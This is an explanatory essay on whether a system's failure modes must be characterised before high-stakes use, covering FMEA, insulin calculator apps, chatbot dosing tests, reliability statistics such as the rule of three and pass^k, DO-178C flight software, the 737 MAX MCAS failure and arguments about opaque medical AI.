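# Deciding whether a system's failure modes must be characterised before it is trusted in high-stakes use

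## What it means to characterise failure modes, and what one output can show

A failure mode is a distinct way in which a system can go wrong. A medical alarm can miss a sick patient or go off for a healthy one, and a chatbot can give two different answers to the same question. Characterising a failure mode means establishing what it looks like, under what conditions it occurs, how often, how severe it is, and whether anyone would notice. Engineers routinely do this for pumps and brakes. It is less settled whether people must also do it for software before letting it influence a consequential decision, and aviation regulators, hospitals, banks, courts and ordinary chatbot users have answered that question differently.

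Testing a system to characterise its failure modes takes time and money, and in the meantime people go without a tool that might have served them better than what they have. Skipping the tests also has harms, which usually appear later and often fall on somebody else. Weighing the two requires a way of listing failures, a few distinctions, and some arithmetic on how much a string of good results can prove.

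### Listing the ways a tool can fail

The standard engineering method is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which is widely used in the aerospace and car industries and was taken up by hospitals in the early 1990s. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) describe the hospital version in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*. A team from several professions picks a risky process, draws it as a flowchart, and writes down what could fail at each step, why, and with what effect. The team then ranks each failure, usually from 1 to 10, for severity, probability and detectability. In *Data-driven FMEA approach for hazard identification and risk evaluation in digital health*, a high detectability rank means a low chance that anyone spots the failure before it does harm. Multiplying the three ranks gives a "risk priority number" between 1 and 1,000, and the team works on the failures with the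 highest numbers first.

Some apps tell people with diabetes how much insulin to inject before a meal. Such an app divides the carbohydrate in the meal by a personal factor, then usually adds a correction, which is the gap between measured and target blood glucose divided by a second personal factor. Huckvale, Adomaviciute and colleagues (2015), in *Smartphone apps for calculating insulin dose*, tested 46 of these calculators and found only one without problems. The failure modes below come from their tests, but the ranks are illustrative.

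| Failure mode | Effect on the patient | Severity | Frequency | Detection (10 = hardest to notice) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose on screen does not update after the user changes an entry | Injects a dose worked out from other figures; possible severe low blood sugar | 9 | 3 | 8 | 216 |
| Glucose field takes whole numbers only | Dose slightly too high or too low, meal after meal | 3 | 9 | 8 | 216 |
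| App treats a missing glucose reading as zero | Correction comes out negative, so the dose is too low | 6 | 4 | 6 | 144 |
| App accepts an impossible entry, such as a negative number | Absurd dose, which most users would question | 9 | 2 | 3 | 54 |

Huckvale and colleagues found that in 17 of the 46 apps the output did not reliably follow changes in the input, 22 violated a basic clinical assumption (for example, by treating a missing reading as zero), and 42 lacked proper limits on the numbers a user could type. These figures show how many apps have each defect. A full characterisation would also need to establish how often a given app produces a wrong dose in daily use.

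The top two rows of the table both score 216, although one describes a possible emergency and the other a small, steady inaccuracy. Multiplying the ranks is a problem because they are ordinal, which means they give an order but not the distances between ranks. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product has no clear meaning. Raising the severity by one point also has uneven effects, adding 24 to the first row's score and 72 to the second's. Shebl and colleagues, relaying an earlier critique by Bowles, add that only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur as scores, and that 60, 72 and 120 each arise from 24 different combinations of ranks. Hospitals also disagree on the scales. *Use of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Methods*, a review of studies from children's hospitals, reports cut-offs for "high risk" of 65 in one study, 150 in another and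 212.5 in a third, and scores for dose calculation errors ranging from 60 to 234.

A more serious weakness is that the list may be incomplete. Shebl and colleagues had two hospital teams analyse the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin, then compared the results with three years of incident reports from the same hospitals. Of 22 relevant incidents, nine were of kinds that neither team had listed, and seven of those nine were omitted doses. The staff were experienced and had listed many ways to give the drugs wrongly, but they had not listed failing to give them at all. The comparison cannot yield true frequencies, because 22 reports are few and staff do not report everything. But it does show that such a table is conjecture until someone checks it against records or tests.

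### Three demands that people run together

Someone who says that doctors must "understand" a tool before they use it may want its failures measured, its workings explained, or its errors caught by a process safeguard, such as a second check, an alarm or an appeal. A tool can meet any one of these demands without meeting the other two.

Researchers often measure a system's failures without explaining what causes them. Bizer, Garcia Valencia and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-constrained AI enhances tacrolimus dosing accuracy in kidney transplant care*, gave the language model GPT-4 a hospital's written rules for dosing tacrolimus, a drug that keeps the body from rejecting a transplanted kidney. They tested it on 288 simulated cases and sorted every departure from the rules by kind and severity. In 40 cases (13.9%) the error could have harmed a patient, for instance by moving the dose in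 the wrong direction. After they tightened the instructions, that number fell to three, all near a threshold in the protocol. Overall adherence to the protocol rose from 73% to 92%, but rounding errors also rose from 7 to 32, which would not be visible from the overall figure alone. These findings did not require an explanation of how GPT-4 arrives at a dose, but counting errors would not have prevented any bad doses in a clinic. Because the cases were tidy and simulated, the error rates may also not carry over to a ward.

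The insulin calculators show that knowing how a system is meant to work does not reveal all the ways it can fail. They use school arithmetic, and some developers printed the formula in the app. Of the 21 apps whose formula Huckvale and colleagues could obtain, three did not follow it. Reading a formula also would not reveal that a screen fails to refresh.

Chatbots complicate this because they produce explanations on request. In *User Beware* (2026), Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues asked the free versions of six chatbots for antibiotic doses for patients with failing kidneys, then asked how they had reached their answers. When the replies included pharmacological equations, the equations suited the question 95% of the time. But when an investigator put the same questions to the same chatbot three times, the recommended daily dose varied by an average of 50% for OpenEvidence, the most consistent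 of the six, and 469% for ChatGPT, measured against the lowest dose given. In one reply, Claude correctly calculated a ten-kilogram child's drug clearance but recommended 320 to 400 milligrams a day, where the literature supports 800 to 1,200. The tests date from the summer of 2025, and later versions may do better. But in any version, a chatbot's explanation is another output, produced in the same way as the dose, so it is not independent evidence of how the chatbot reached that dose.

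Suppose that a pharmacist recalculates every dose by hand before the drug leaves the pharmacy. She can catch many wrong doses without knowing the calculator's code or its error rate. But her check works only to the extent that it is independent, since the same app would give her the same wrong number, and someone ought to have measured how often she misses errors. Timing also matters. Nearly all the chatbot replies in the study by Hambrick and colleagues advised measuring the level of the drug in the patient's blood, which is sound practice but reveals a wrong dose only after the patient has had it.

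### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude towards a system, while reliance is acting on its outputs. The distinction owes much to a 2004 paper on automation by John Lee and Katrina See, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) applies it to advice from AI. A nurse may distrust a dose calculator but use it every day because the ward has nothing else, while a consultant may think highly of it and never open it. Overreliance means acting on outputs that are wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting outputs that are right. To avoid both, a person has to tell good advice from bad in each case, so a survey of how much users trust a tool is poor evidence of whether they use it well.

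To help a user decide which outputs to check, a characterisation of failure modes has to show where errors tend to occur, not just how often. A clinician who knows only that a tool departs from protocol in one case in twelve has no more reason to doubt the current dose than the last one. If she knows that the dangerous errors occur near the thresholds, she can check those cases by hand and accept the rest. The three errors left in the tacrolimus test are far too few to establish such a pattern.

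### What a run of successes proves

Suppose that a system fails with some unknown probability p on each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. A clean record is then surprising if p is large and unremarkable if p is small, and one can look for the value of p at which a clean record would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

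Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is very nearly −3, so p, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n independent trials with no failure, is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the "rule of three". The bound is about 1% after 300 failure-free trials and about one in a thousand after 3,000. Reaching aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours would take about three billion failure-free hours.

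The same equation applies to a single trial, but the approximation is inaccurate there, and the exact answer is p = 0.95. At this level of confidence, one good output rules out only systems that fail more than 95% of the time.

The rule is often used in drug safety. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that when no patient in a trial suffers a suspected side effect, analysts use 3/n to state how common the effect could still be, and they can do the same for subgroups. If only 30 of the 300 clean trials involved children, the bound for children is about 10%, and if none did, the trials provide no evidence about children.

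The formula also holds only if the testers would have recognised any failure that occurred. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking of any report of "zero events" how thorough the methods of detection were, and how many patients the researchers followed and for how long. A tester who glances at 300 doses and finds them plausible has checked only for doses that look implausible to her, so she could miss wrong doses that look plausible.

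### Two systems with the same score

So far p has been one number for the whole system. But real systems fail more often on some tasks than on others. Systems built on language models, which usually pick their words partly at random, may also succeed at a task on one run (one execution on one input) and fail at it on another. Accuracy, the share of outputs that are correct, does not separate failures due to task difficulty from failures due to this randomness.

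Two systems can both score 90% on a single pass and still fail in different ways. System A always solves nine tasks in ten and always fails the tenth, while system B solves every task with probability 0.9. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents (programs in which a language model operates software tools to complete a task), proposed a measure that separates them. The measure, pass^k, is the chance that all of k independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. For A, pass^8 is 90%, while for B it is 0.9^8, or about 43%. The older measure pass@k, the chance that at least one attempt in k succeeds, suits programming tasks, where an automatic test can pick out the attempt that worked. It is less suitable for customer service, because a customer whose refund goes to the wrong account gets no benefit from other attempts that would have succeeded.

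| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on a single run | 90% | 90% |
| pass^8 (all eight runs correct) | 90% | 43% |
| pass@8 (at least one of eight correct) | 90% | almost 100% |
| Tasks on which two runs differ in success | none | 18% |
| Correct by majority vote of three runs | 90% | 97% |

One output per task cannot distinguish A from B, however many tasks the testers use. If they draw tasks at random from a large pool, each output is correct with probability 0.9 under either system, and the two sets of results have the same statistical distribution. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives the variance of an average score as the variance of success rates between tasks plus the average noise within a task, all divided by the number of tasks. For A, the variance between tasks is 0.09 and the noise is zero. For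 B, the variance between tasks is zero and the noise is 0.09 divided by the number of runs per task. With one run per task, both sums are 0.09. Running every task twice would distinguish the systems, because B would succeed once and fail once on about 18 tasks in a hundred, and A on none.

A and B also need different remedies. With A, repeating the question is useless, and it makes sense to find out what distinguishes the tasks it fails and send those to a person. With B, any task can fail, but a vote among several runs removes most of the errors. Someone who knows only that accuracy is 90% cannot tell which remedy to use. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of accuracy as a summary in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, and they use repeated runs to score how consistently an agent succeeds or fails.

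For any average success rate p, pass^k lies between p^k, where every task is equally uncertain (B), and p, where the system always or never solves each task (A). Real systems fall in between. Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *FinancialAuditBench*, gave eleven models 45 auditing tasks, with eight runs each. The best model passed 69% of single attempts and 44% of tasks on all eight. Had every task been equally hard for it, the second figure would have been about 5%, so most of its successes were repeatable, like A's. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), which reports five repeats of each task, an agent passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 of them every time. Rankings can also change. With 20 attempts per task in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), GPT-6 Astra came fifth on average success and second on succeeding every time. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) finds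 that published scores too often rest on a single run and are too rarely reported with the number of runs.

If a task succeeds on six runs out of eight, 15 of the 28 possible pairs of runs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%. That figure describes those eight runs. *Bank-World* (2026) points out that it can be read as a probability for new attempts only if attempts are independent and the setup stays fixed. A supplier who updates the model breaks the second condition. Milletarì and Kundu stress that more runs on the same tasks do not fix a set of tasks that does not resemble the work the system will do.

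Pass^k also cannot distinguish a system that wavers from one that is consistently wrong, because it scores a task as zero whether the system fails every run or only some. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning, therefore also reports how often all runs return the same verdict, right or wrong. Subtracting pass^k from that agreement rate gives the share of cases in which the system makes the same mistake every time, an error that asking again will not reveal.

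### When a study is worth its cost

Whether to pay for characterising a system's failures depends partly on how much money it would save. Suppose a hospital group will use a tool 10,000 times, each uncaught failure costs $20,000, and a study to characterise the failures costs $200,000. The study pays for itself if it averts ten uncaught failures, or 0.1% of uses.

By the rule of three, 300 clean trials are compatible with a failure rate as high as 1%, which would mean 100 failures and a loss of two million, so they cannot show that further study is a waste. After 3,000 clean trials the bound is 0.1%, or ten failures, and a further study could at best break even. In either case, a study prevents no losses unless somebody would act on its result by repairing the tool, restricting it, adding a check or rejecting it.

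The answer depends heavily on the facts of the case. Detection may matter most. At a failure rate of 1%, a pharmacist who catches 80 of the 100 errors leaves 20, and the study must avert half of those to pay for itself. If she catches 95, only five remain, too few for the study to pay for itself. Reversibility matters because it changes the size of the loss. If staff can undo an error for 500, the study must avert 400 failures. If an error kills and the hospital puts the loss at five million, a 4% chance of averting one death is enough. The threshold is inversely proportional to the number of uses and rises to 1% at 1,000 uses, which is one reason a tool that goes to every hospital in a country deserves more testing than a spreadsheet on one ward.

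Waiting for the study can cost more than it saves if existing practice is less accurate than the tool. For example, if doctors working by hand err in 2% of cases and the tool errs in 1%, every 1,000 uses the hospital postpones lead to ten extra errors, which cost another 200,000.

The sum counts ten failures in one night the same as ten over ten years, although a fault in shared software can affect every site that runs it at once. It also adds up gains and losses as if they fell on one party, although the developers of the insulin calculators would have paid for the testing and their users would have suffered the overdoses. Of the 46 apps, 27 carried a clinical disclaimer, and four of those disclaimers told people not to use the app for treatment, even though its makers advertised it as a dose calculator.

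## Flight software: relying on process where testing cannot reach the required failure rate

In the 1980s airliner manufacturers began to put computers between the pilot's controls and the surfaces that steer the aircraft. Regulators had to decide how much a manufacturer must know about the software on these computers before the aircraft carries passengers. They require more evidence for software whose failure could do more harm.

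### From hazard to evidence

For each function of an aircraft, engineers ask what would happen if it failed, or if it operated when it should not. They put each of these "failure conditions" in a category from minor to catastrophic. The guidance to rule 25.1309, which American and European regulators share in most respects, sets how rare the conditions in each category must be. DO-178C, a standard that the industry body RTCA published in 2011, assigns a software level to each category and lists the objectives that developers must meet.

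| Worst effect of a failure | Category | Probability allowed per flight hour | Software level | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | A | 71 | Every condition within every decision |
| Serious or fatal injury to a few people | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 | Every decision |
| Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | Major | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 | Every statement |
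| Slightly more work for the crew | Minor | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 | No coverage target |
| None | No safety effect | No limit | E | 0 | No coverage target |

The limit of one failure per billion flight hours comes from historical records, which suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours, with roughly a tenth of them due to aircraft systems. If an aircraft has about a hundred potential catastrophic failure conditions, each is allowed a hundredth of that tenth. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, note that this limit is less extreme than it looks, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure in a given critical system, and each aircraft has many such systems.

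But they also say the target excludes software faults. Engineers calculate how often sensors, wires and processors will break, but they assign software a level instead. An earlier edition of the standard explained that its drafters had looked for ways to estimate the probability of errors left in software after checking, found none reliable enough, and therefore set no numerical requirement. DO-178C keeps that position.

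### Why testing falls short

A billion hours is about 114,000 years, and by the rule of three a single machine would have to run three times that long without a failure to demonstrate the required failure rate. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, examined the obvious ways around this and found that none worked.

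Testing many copies at once shortens the wait for a failure. For a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, Butler and Finelli put the expected wait for one failure at 1.14 million years with one copy, 114,155 years with ten and 114 years with ten thousand. They thought the cost of such systems would rarely allow more than ten copies.

Another approach is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as six bugs were removed. Butler and Finelli fitted a line to the logarithm of those rates and found that a program handling ten inputs a second would reach the target after 23 bugs were removed. But later bugs appear so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, the estimated wait for the last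 bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years, even on the generous assumption that the line stays straight far beyond the data.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that the returns diminish because bugs that cause frequent failures show up early, while those that remain show up rarely and each add little to the failure rate. In one set of large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. When a command and control system was tested, the estimated time between failures grew by a factor of 3.6 while total testing time grew by a factor of almost 12. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so for a critical system the safest course is to count only the failure-free hours since the last change.

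Running tests faster than real time helps with slow systems. If a program takes one input a minute and testers can run it a thousand times faster, the testing time Butler and Finelli calculated falls to between 19 and 66 years. But a flight control system takes ten or more inputs a second and usually keeps its computer busy, so testers can't speed it up much. They also have to check whether each output was right. Computers have since become much faster, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that very extensive simulated testing is now feasible. The doubt is then whether the simulator resembles the aircraft and whether the program that checks the outputs is correct.

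### What a failure-free record licenses

Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper also asks what one may believe about a program that has run for some time without failing. They treat the failure rate as unknown and let a person's prior beliefs about it change with the evidence. For someone who starts with no useful beliefs, the chance of surviving a further time t after a failure-free period t₀ is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

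If t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure therefore has even odds of running another thousand, and about a 1% chance of failing on the next ten-hour flight. To have even odds of running a billion hours without failure, it must already have done so for a billion hours.

Someone with a strong prior belief in a system's reliability can claim more than the testing alone supports, but the claim then rests mainly on that belief. In one published example, a tester who wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failing, but will test it for only a thousand, has to be almost that confident before testing begins. A good record on long flights in cruise also provides little evidence about landings in a crosswind.

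A program may already be good enough for a billion hours, or contain no faults at all, but nobody could know this before the aircraft enters service. Butler and Finelli saw two options, relaxing the requirement to a level that tests can reach or giving up on showing by experiment that software meets it, and found neither appealing. Britain's nuclear regulator took something like the first option, and aviation took the second. The regulator's draft guidance of 1991 did not let a designer claim that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so the rest of the protection had to come from separate equipment.

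### What regulators accept instead

DO-178C requires developers to link every requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. They must also be able to trace the links backwards, so that they can find code that serves no requirement. At Level A, people who did not produce the work must carry out the checks for 30 of the 71 objectives. Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised.

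Suppose that software allows reverse thrust only if the pilot has selected it and either the wheels are spinning or a switch detects the aircraft's weight on them. Those three conditions have eight combinations. The Level A criterion, modified condition/decision coverage, requires tests in which each condition on its own changes the outcome, and four well-chosen combinations are enough. These tests can expose a condition that was coded incorrectly or has no effect, but not one that nobody thought to require, because there is no code for it.

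This process is a careful search for mistakes, and software that survives it plausibly has fewer of them, but it is hard to say how many fewer. Littlewood and Strigini calculate how much a perfect record would show about a development method. If a method has succeeded in all n of its projects, and one starts with no view of how good it is, the probability that the next project succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 20 successes, that is about 95%, which leaves about a 5% chance that the next system misses its target. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the new project resembles the old ones and that somebody has confirmed each earlier success. When Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in 2011, they found little hard evidence that the recommended practices worked, and complained that the industry had not collected it.

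Defenders of the system can cite a service record that is better evidence than most industries have, but it is not enough to show that the software meets the target. Airliners have flown with critical software for decades, and fatal accidents that investigators trace to code departing from its requirements are extremely rare, if there are any. The fleet in Littlewood and Strigini's example, with 1,000 aircraft and 30 years of flying, accumulates about 100 million hours. If it never suffered the failure in question, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be three per 100 million hours, which is thirty times the permitted rate. The aircraft would by then be at the end of their service lives. Pooling the records of many aircraft types gives more hours but combines data from different programs. A good record can also end abruptly. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three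 minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

According to Littlewood and Strigini, others have defended DO-178 by arguing that regulators are right not to ask for a failure rate of one in a billion, since nobody can demonstrate it. That impossibility makes the number useless as a test, but it doesn't make the process DO-178 requires instead adequate. A better defence starts from the distinction their 2011 paper draws between two kinds of evidence. Reviews and test coverage aim to leave no faults, so they are evidence about the chance that the program is perfect, while a record of operation is evidence about how often an imperfect program fails. A regulator could combine the two if somebody measured how often programs that pass the process later prove to have serious faults.

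### Whether independent programs fail independently

Redundancy can reduce the testing needed to show a very low failure rate if the redundant programs fail independently. When three teams write the same program separately and the aircraft acts on the majority answer, at least two versions must fail together for the system to fail. Butler and Finelli suppose that each version fails once in a million runs. With independent failures, two or more would fail together in about three runs in a trillion. At one run a second, that is about one system failure in 100 million hours, though testers would only have to measure failure rates of one in a million. Without independence, the same three programs could produce anything from no system failures to about a 1% chance of failure in an hour.

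*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of this assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from one carefully checked specification and were told not to discuss the task with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been tested on several million.

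Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of cases. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on roughly 126 cases. They did so on 1,255, a difference of about 100 standard deviations, which chance does not explain. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

The faults were ordinary mistakes by people who knew how to program. Four of the students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but sometimes wrong with limited precision. More than one checked whether three points lay on a line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also means they do. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs, including programs written at different universities.

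Even when teams never influence each other, we should expect their versions to fail together more often than independence predicts, because some inputs are harder than others. Let θ be the chance that a newly written version fails on a given input. It is high for awkward inputs and low for easy ones. If two versions are written independently, the chance that both fail on a random input is the average of θ², which equals the square of the average of θ plus the variance of θ. If their failures were independent, the chance would be only the square of the average. Suppose that 1% of inputs are awkward, and that a version has a 10% chance of failing on each of those and never fails elsewhere. Each version then fails on an average of one in 1,000 inputs. Independence predicts a joint failure on one in a million, but the true figure is one in 10,000.

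Knight and Leveson did not conclude that multiple versions are useless, and they were careful not to overgeneralise from one problem and short programs, most of them written by students with little professional experience. Proponents of the technique attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. A later review, *Modelling software design diversity* by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, finds clear evidence that using different versions brings some gain in reliability over a single one. But a designer can no longer calculate the size of that gain by multiplying the versions' failure probabilities, and measuring it directly would again take too long. Butler and Finelli point out that if two versions failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it.

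With redundancy, the software can be less reliable if the aircraft can fly safely without it. On the Airbus A310, two different programs controlled the slats and flaps. If their outputs disagreed for long enough, the system disconnected and the crew landed with backup procedures. This approach fails only if both programs make the same mistake at the same time, or if the crew cannot manage without the system.

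### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the 737 MAX in 2017. One crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward, and they tend to push the nose up further when it is already high. Boeing added software called MCAS to counter this by moving the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. In the original design, MCAS needed two signals, a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) and a high load on the aircraft, and it could move the tail by only 0.6 degrees. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, where the load signal was no use, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A fault in a single angle-of-attack sensor could now activate MCAS. If the pilot corrected with the trim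 switches, MCAS could activate again five seconds later.

Boeing's hazard assessment classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major". Regulators do not accept a design in which one failure can lead to a catastrophe, but their rules allowed a single sensor for a major condition. The classification depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and begin to counter it within about three seconds, and that they would switch off the motor that moves the tail if necessary.

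In September 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board described how Boeing had checked this assumption. Boeing's engineers used a simulator to make the tail move as MCAS would move it, but they did not simulate the sensor fault that would cause the movement. A real fault also set off the stall warning, which shakes the control column violently, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews of both flights had to make sense of all this at once. The Lion Air crew had also not been told in their manuals that MCAS existed.

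Indonesia's final report listed nine contributing factors. It found that the assumptions about pilots had followed industry guidelines but were wrong. Those assumptions, along with an incomplete review of the other warnings, had led Boeing to accept the single sensor. The report also cited a miscalibrated replacement sensor and poor reporting of the same fault from the previous flight. An international panel convened by the FAA concluded that the documents Boeing submitted did not evaluate MCAS as a complete function, and that the FAA knew too little about it. A US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS activation in a simulator in 2012, and had called the result catastrophic. Investigators still disagree about how much weight to give the crews' actions. The US National Transportation Safety Board accepted MCAS as a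 cause of the Ethiopian crash but objected that Ethiopia's report said too little about the pilots.

The MCAS code met its requirements, and tracing those requirements to the code or exercising every condition in it would have confirmed that. The mistake was made earlier, in the severity assigned to a failure mode and in the belief that pilots would notice and correct the failure in time. A few simulator sessions with ordinary airline pilots and a realistic sensor fault, far less work than a billion-hour test, could have cast serious doubt on that belief.

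After the first crash, an internal FAA analysis estimated that without a correction the fleet might suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency reminded pilots of the procedure for a runaway stabilizer and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash happened before that software was ready. The version that the FAA approved in November 2020 compares the readings from both sensors, acts only once per event, and leaves the pilot enough control to overcome it.

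### Software that nobody wrote as requirements

Machine learning weakens another part of the process. If a neural network is required to recognise runways in camera images, engineers cannot divide that requirement into smaller ones and link each to its own lines of code. Structural coverage is also of little use to the tester, because many networks execute all of their instructions on any image. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* attributes the difficulty to such systems gaining their abilities "by learning rather than design", without the engineering principles that normally guide a designer.

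The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone furthest towards rules. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) sets out the evidence it wants in place of line-by-line tracing. Developers would define the conditions in which the system may operate and show that their data represent those conditions. They would also have to show that the model withstands disturbances and performs adequately on cases absent from its training data. Someone would have to watch for deterioration once the system is in use. The effort required would depend on the risk and on how far people rely on the output. A tool might need no approval of its own if somebody independently verifies every result.

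On 10 November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, a formal proposal with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA presents them as its response to the European Union's AI Act. The consultation lasted three months. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to build the general framework into the rules for particular parts of aviation. EASA's conference paper, written for September 2026, lists only the first proposal. In June 2026 EASA released a draft of its third concept paper, the last under the current plan. The draft (EASA, 2026) extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to operations with no person present. Comments on the draft closed on 12 August 2026, and both it and NPA 2025-07 remain proposals.

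The FAA's roadmap is a plan for developing methods of assurance and contains no equivalent of DO-178C for learned software. Manufacturers on both sides of the Atlantic are writing a joint standard through their industry bodies. The draft that SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) presented at an FAA meeting in August 2025 covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. For airborne systems it goes no higher than Level C, which would exclude learned components from functions whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. That limit depends on the hazard assessment being right, and Boeing had classified an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", the highest category the draft allows. EASA asks applicants, among other questions, whether the role they expect of the human is realistic in abnormal operations.

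## Medical AI that cannot be explained: whether accuracy is enough

The draft aviation standard would keep learned software out of functions whose failure could be hazardous, but hospitals already use such software to read scans and predict which patients are at risk. Many of these systems rely on deep learning, in which a program adjusts a very large number of internal weights until its outputs match the known answers in past cases. People call such systems black boxes because their developers can describe how they trained them but usually cannot explain in medical terms why they rated one patient as high risk and another as low.

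Some doctors and ethicists object to treating patients on the advice of a system whose outputs cannot be explained. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London replied that medicine often does without such explanations, and that requiring them could lead to deaths.

### London's argument from drugs

London begins with structural engineering, where the demand for explanation makes sense. An engineer can say why a bridge will stand because engineers know a great deal about materials and loads. Other people can use her explanation to check or improve the design.

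Doctors often know that a treatment works long before they know why. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism, and after half a century of using lithium they are still uncertain how it steadies mood. Plausible theories have also misled them. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue made breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that this was false. About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, and half of those that reach the last stage of trials fail there. London concludes that in medicine a careful test is often better grounds for trust than a theory of why something should work.

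Doctors' judgement is often opaque too. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for an elderly patient with several illnesses draws on associations she may be unable to put into words, and an equally qualified colleague might decide differently. A computer model is at least easier to test.

London also doubts that doctors would learn what they want to know from an explanation of a deep learning system. The system finds associations in records, which need not be causal. One model associated a negative cocaine test with a higher chance of readmission to hospital. A doctor who knows this still does not know how to keep anyone out of hospital, and might be tempted to use the model for a purpose nobody has tested. A hospital that picks a less accurate model because it is simpler will misdiagnose more patients. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" when there is no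 evidence of a benefit that makes up for these errors.

### What a drug trial finds out

The comparison with drugs depends on what a test of medical AI measures. Developers often report accuracy, which leaves out much of what a doctor would want to know about a drug. Suppose that 50 patients in 1,000 have a disease. Each of these three imaginary tools is 95% accurate:

| | Sick patients missed (of 50) | Healthy patients wrongly flagged (of 950) | Accuracy |
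|---|---|---|---|
| Tool 1 | 50 | 0 | 95% |
| Tool 2 | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Tool 3 | 0 | 50 | 95% |

Tool 1 labels everyone healthy. If the disease kills people who go untreated and a blood test can settle the doubtful cases, tool 3 is by far the best. Reporting misses and false alarms separately would distinguish the tools, but it would not show which patients each tool misses or what happens to them.

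In a drug trial, researchers give the drug to one group and a placebo or the usual treatment to another, then count recoveries, deaths and side effects in both. This lets them find harms that nobody predicted. London cites a trial of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A in people at high risk of lung cancer. The researchers stopped it early because participants who took the supplements had more cancer and more deaths than the control group, although many people had expected high doses of vitamins to prevent disease. If the researchers had only tested whether the pills raised vitamin levels in the blood, they could have judged them a success.

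A trial characterises a system's failures in a way that an accuracy score does not, but even a trial with thousands of patients can miss a rare harm. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, add that trials often enrol unrepresentative patients and can quickly go out of date.

London asks for more than accuracy. He wants developers to state which decisions they have tested a system for, to try it on several sets of data, and to look for the conditions in which it fails. He also wants them to compare it with current care in trials that measure effects on patients, and to keep auditing it once it is in use. After all this, doctors would know a good deal about the system's failures without knowing how it works. But his argument gives little support to a system that has only scored well on stored images.

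Rich Caruana and colleagues reported in 2015 that a model trained on pneumonia records ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This was true in the records, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment saved many of them. But a hospital that used the ranking to decide whom to send home would have turned away people who badly needed care. More records from the same hospitals would not have revealed the danger, since the asthmatics in those records would also have done well.

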